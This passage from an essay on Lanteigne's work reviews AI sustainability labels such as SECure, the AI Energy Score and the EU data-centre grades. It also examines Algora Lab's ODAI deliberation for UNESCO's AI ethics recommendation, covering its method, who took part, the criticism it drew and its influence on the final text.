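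That large effect supports the authors' basic assumption. It may be smaller outside an experiment, where the label is less prominent and the user has real work to finish. Most participants who saw the grades still chose the chatbot with an F. Klesel and Messer tested a single familiar scale, modelled on the EU label for household appliances, and a mark that mixed carbon with data rights would be harder to read.

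Both chatbots were secretly the same model, but people who had picked the "efficient" one were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Participants chose their own chatbot, so those who chose the greener one may have been harder to please. Still, the result suggests that users, as well as researchers, may see efficient AI as inferior.

Organisations may be better customers for a certificate than individuals. The University of Cambridge reports that the Wellcome Trust and Cancer Research UK, two large research funders, now require applicants to hold a laboratory sustainability certificate. This gives scientists who need a grant a reason to get certified even if they don't care about carbon. A Cambridge team runs Green DiSC, a certificate for research groups that do a lot of computing, and has given its first six Bronze awards.

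### What came afterwards

The project page for Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley's *SECure* describes the work as "in its infancy" and lists five presentations at conferences and workshops, but no pilot and no certified product. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes SECure, and Gamundani reproduced a summary of it for the United Nations University in *AI Governance Incomplete Without Considering Impact Carbon and Social Footprints*. Neither page is evidence that anyone used SECure.

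Gupta kept working on the problem. In the Green Software Foundation's *Honoring Abhishek Gupta*, a colleague credits him with a "pivotal role" in the foundation's Software Carbon Intensity standard, which measures emissions from software. The foundation ratified a version for AI in December 2025, with one score for a system's provider and another for its consumer. This doesn't show that either standard grew out of SECure.

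The closest working label is the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, developed with several partners. *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* introduced a ranking of 166 models across ten tasks, such as summarising text and generating images. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score*, testers must run every model on the same type of chip, and the most efficient models get five stars. Hugging Face recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose one only because its competitors improved.

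The score is recalculated regularly, which resembles SECure's short-lived certificates, but it covers much less. It leaves out training, privacy and labour, and it measures energy instead of carbon, so a model gets the same rating whether it runs on hydropower or coal. This narrow scope probably made the score possible, since testers can measure a chip's electricity use in an afternoon, while nobody has agreed on a unit for data sovereignty. Hugging Face also offers template contract clauses that require suppliers to disclose their scores, which gives companies a way to act on them.

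In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that developers who don't know this figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used, and that technical standards for the documentation are not yet available. The documentation is for regulators rather than consumers. *VERA*, a 2026 paper on a tool for checking AI systems against the Act, notes that even an organisation running someone else's open model may be unable to observe the figures.

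In April 2026 the European Commission began consulting AI developers for a study that would support the design of a possible public label, as reported in MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The label would cover emissions as well as energy, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

The Commission has moved faster on data centres. In September 2026 it adopted rules for labels with separate A-to-G grades for energy and water, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* gives August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. The energy grade is based on the ratio of a building's total electricity use to the amount that reaches its computers, and an A requires 1.15 or less. This rewards efficient cooling, but a company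 could still run a needlessly large model in an A-rated building.

The European Commission is also consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards for data centres and plans to propose a law in 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Unlike SECure, such standards would not depend on what buyers choose.

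## What did Lanteigne do at Algora Lab and afterwards?

By September 2020 Lanteigne was an ethics analyst at Algora Lab, while still working for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and studying for a master's degree. Their one known publication from the lab is a French article of May 2021 about the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (ODAI), in which 611 people from 54 countries discussed a draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI. In it, Lanteigne and their co-authors openly discuss the faults of the process, which they had run themselves. The article is also the last dated record of Lanteigne's career.

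### The lab and the degree

According to Mila's *Portrait of Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, researchers at Dilhac's Algora Lab develop a "deliberative approach" to governing AI, in which citizens debate the rules. Dilhac had already tried this approach on the Montreal Declaration. More than 500 people joined its workshops, and the seven principles first proposed became ten in the final version.

Lanteigne's job title comes from a single byline, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's September 2020 report on publication norms, which gives no start date for the job.

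Lanteigne was a master's student in public policy at Concordia in June 2020. The undated staff page of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes them as a "Graduate Student in Public Policy". The May 2021 article lists Concordia as their second affiliation, after Algora Lab, so they were probably still enrolled when they worked on it. None of these sources gives a thesis title or a graduation date.

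### A deliberation for UNESCO

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, decided in November 2019 to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI. A group of experts published a first version with 58 policy recommendations in May 2020. UNESCO then collected comments through an online survey with more than 800 responses, regional meetings with more than 500 participants, and workshops for citizens and other interested groups. Algora Lab and Mila ran the workshops under the name ODAI, with money from the governments of Quebec and Canada.

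The organisers planned to hold the workshops in person, but the pandemic forced most of them online. Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* announced about 60 online workshops in 25 countries. The team held only 48 sessions but reached more than 50 countries.

In *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (2021), Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues call the ODAI the first international citizen deliberation on AI ethics. The seven authors write as "our team", which suggests that Lanteigne helped to run the deliberation, but they don't say who did what. They count 611 participants, whereas UNESCO's figure is about 500. Their count is more convincing because they break it down by type of session. They also describe who took part, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's 2020 workshop reports did not.

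They chose deliberation because published AI ethics guidelines shared many broad principles, but people still disagreed about what those principles meant in practice, and few of the guidelines had drawn on citizens' views. Algora Lab's guide for the public, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, explains how deliberation differs from other ways of involving people. Consulting citizens means gathering opinions they already hold. In deliberation, citizens exchange arguments to reach a collective decision, and may change their minds. Co-construction involves them from the first ideas onwards.

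### Inside a workshop

A standard workshop brought together eight to ten people for two hours and 45 minutes. The facilitator read out an illustrated scenario, set in everyday life, about a possible use of AI. Each scenario covered one of seven themes, such as education, the environment or access to data. Participants took five minutes to write down the values and ethical issues they saw in the scenario, then pooled their notes and chose three priorities, such as a conflict between privacy and security.

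They then turned to UNESCO's recommendations on the theme and put three tests to each:

- **Relevance:** does the recommendation fit the scenario?
- **Sufficiency:** does it deal with the main ethical questions that the scenario raises?
- **Applicability:** could people put it into practice in that setting?

Suppose a school uses software to predict which pupils will drop out, and a recommendation asks governments to train teachers in AI. A group might find the recommendation relevant, since teachers will act on the predictions, but insufficient, since parents still can't contest them. Whether it is applicable depends on the country's training budget. A single score would not show how the recommendation does on each of these criteria.

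The handbook for facilitators, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, allows only half an hour for the ratings, including five minutes of silent work. In a group of ten, that leaves each person less than two and a half minutes to explain their choices, because the group also has to look for a common answer in that time. In the next stage, participants had an hour to criticise the recommendations, add to them or rewrite them completely.

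The team recruited local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. The facilitators helped find participants, ran the discussion and wrote a summary for the team in Montreal. Each received individual training, and two team members were on call to help. Under the handbook, facilitators were to keep their opinions to themselves, and the whole job was expected to take about a working day. Noiseau and colleagues valued them because they spoke the participants' language, knew what was polite, and came from communities that would trust them more readily than a stranger from Montreal.

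Only 287 of the 611 participants took part in this format, in 37 workshops. The other 324 attended 11 larger sessions of about two hours, with an average of 29 participants each. The team called these sessions *délibinaires*, a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge that they left less time for argument and did not fully achieve the aims of deliberation, which are to let people revise their preferences and reach a decision together. By the lab's own definitions, then, more than half of the participants took part in something closer to a consultation.

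### Who took part

The organisers wanted equal numbers of men and women, and 49 per cent of participants were women. In a survey after the sessions, 41 per cent of respondents said they belonged to a marginalised group. In other respects the participants were unlike the world's population. Of those surveyed, 73 per cent had a university degree, 65 per cent were aged 18 to 34, and none were aged 65 to 74. People without an internet connection could not take part.

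Noiseau and colleagues attribute the imbalance to unequal access to public debate, which depends on money, class, cultural norms and education. Their recruitment method probably added to the imbalance, because facilitators found through universities and embassies are likely to know other graduates.

In response, the paper argues that young adults usually have little influence on political decisions, so overrepresenting them is partly a correction. It also says the aim was to find a set of arguments on which people converged through discussion, not to assemble a representative sample of the world's population. It reports that several common positions emerged regardless of culture.

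The second reply is partly right. An argument can be good even if only one person makes it, and a group looking for arguments needs variety more than exact proportions. But having no participants in their late sixties and none without internet access also reduces variety. The claim about convergence is even weaker, because Noiseau and colleagues add that agreement was clearest in countries that held several workshops and where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Graduates from different countries may agree because they share a culture that has little to do with nationality.

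### "Tokenistic" inclusion

The harshest criticism came from a session for Indigenous participants from several countries. They described UNESCO's consultation, and to some extent the ODAI itself, as tokenistic, meaning that it included Indigenous people superficially or for appearances. Some thought the organisers had set the agenda in advance and the results were already decided. The participants objected to being asked so late and called on UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples from the start.

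The article dates this session to 11 August 2019, almost certainly a misprint for 2020. UNESCO had not yet decided to write a recommendation in August 2019, so nobody could have complained then about coming late to the process. The article also places the session at the very end of the workshops, which fits 2020, since Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) dates them from 15 July to 10 August of that year.

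Noiseau and colleagues concede most of the criticism. As far as they knew, UNESCO had held no consultation specifically for Indigenous peoples before setting up the expert group, and the experts had written the text without their advice. The team says it tried to include opinions very critical of the recommendation in its report. With more time, it would also have organised more sessions for Indigenous and other marginalised communities, on terms those communities found satisfactory.

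They are less convincing on the deadline. They suggest that participants may have known how soon the team had to report to UNESCO, and that this may have added to the *perception* that their views would not count for enough. But there really was little time. UNESCO's revised draft is dated 7 September 2020, less than four weeks after the session. In that time the team had to write up the discussion, and the experts had to read the report and change the text, so it was reasonable for participants to doubt that much would come of it.

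The Indigenous participants were asking for what the lab's guide calls co-construction. The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* uses the same word for the ODAI's method, but people who comment on a finished draft have not been involved from the first ideas. The authors' own term, "deliberation", is more accurate.

### Can a polite discussion leave people out?

Noiseau and colleagues also discuss a more general objection, that citizen deliberation about technology makes politics disappear. Organisers want agreement, so they favour people who are willing to compromise. In the article's example, a consultation on nanotechnology, one participant maintained that the technology existed only to control living things for private profit, and would not listen to opposing arguments. The organisers excluded him and blamed the episode on poor recruitment.

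Feminist critics add that such discussions favor impartial, general arguments over lived experience, and that people don't speak on equal terms even when they are formally equal. For instance, women tend to speak less than men. Other critics suspect that the discussions serve to make the public accept technologies that companies and governments have already chosen.

As a precaution, the team held two sessions for women and non-binary people, supported one for members of the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada, and organised others for young people. Most workshops reached agreement, but the team also encouraged facilitators to report disagreements that the group couldn't resolve, so the summary would at least have mentioned the person from the nanotechnology case.

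These measures deal with who speaks and whether dissent gets recorded, but they do less about the framing. Every scenario starts with an AI system in use, and relevance, sufficiency and applicability are all tests of whether a rule would work there, not of whether the system should have been installed. Critics call this way of thinking "technical rationality" because it concerns the best means to an end that someone else has chosen.

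Participants could still avoid the framing in the final hour. Kids Code Jeunesse's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics* describes a session in which young Canadians discussed AI and environmental sustainability. Their proposals went well beyond checking whether a rule suits a scenario. They covered climate and land justice for First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities, and Algora Lab's report includes some of them.

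The suspicion that deliberation merely wins public acceptance is harder to answer, because Noiseau and colleagues list legitimacy as one of deliberation's benefits. Whether that legitimacy is deserved depends largely on whether participants could change the result.

### What reached the final text

Noiseau and colleagues say that the ODAI contributed actively to UNESCO's second draft, and list five points that participants emphasised. They were rightly cautious about the final version, because the text was still under discussion when their article appeared on 20 May 2021. Government experts met to discuss it in April and again in June, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), and member states adopted it on 23 November 2021. All five points have some counterpart in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022),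 though some are much closer than others.

One was the need for recommendations on information and communication. The adopted text has a policy area on the subject. Under it, governments should protect freedom of expression when software moderates or selects content, and ensure that users learn why a platform removed their posts and can appeal.

Another was attention to the emotional and relational side of AI. The Recommendation matches this closely too. It calls for guidelines on how people's dealings with robots affect their relationships with each other, and mentions toy robots, chatbots, companion robots and care for older people. It also asks governments to make people aware of the tendency to treat AI as human. Lanteigne's 2019 essay covers the same subject, including robots as carers and companions. There is no evidence that Lanteigne had anything to do with the wording, and many other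 people were worried about companion robots by then.

Participants had also stressed local context. The Recommendation supports AI services that offer locally relevant content and respect many languages. Governments apply it voluntarily and within their own constitutional arrangements, so they can adapt it to local differences but can also do very little.

The adopted text treats inequalities of power between countries more mildly than the article does. It acknowledges that AI can deepen divisions between countries, and it gives the most technologically advanced countries a responsibility of solidarity towards the least advanced, so that the latter share in the benefits of AI and take part in developing it. This solidarity depends on the goodwill of the countries that already have the power.

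The least certain match is intersectionality, the idea that forms of discrimination combine. A face recognition system may work well enough for white women and for Black men but still fail Black women. The Recommendation prohibits discrimination on a long list of grounds, including race, gender, age and disability, but an auditor could check each ground separately and miss a failure like this.

Under the Recommendation, governments should also involve local and Indigenous communities throughout the life cycle of AI systems used to protect the environment. Indigenous participants said UNESCO had not offered them such early involvement.

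These matches don't prove that the ODAI influenced the Recommendation, because the same ideas could have come from the survey, the regional meetings, the experts or the governments. The Montréal Declaration's account, in which the ODAI report and the experts' work "resulted in" the Recommendation, leaves out the other contributors. A better test would be to compare the May and September 2020 drafts and look for changes that only the ODAI report had proposed.

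### After May 2021

This article seems to be the last public record of Lanteigne's work, and it isn't clear when they left Algora Lab. If Lanteigne wrote a master's thesis, Concordia's records should show when they finished the degree. They may have continued to work in AI ethics, since people who do such work inside a government department or a company often publish nothing under their own names.
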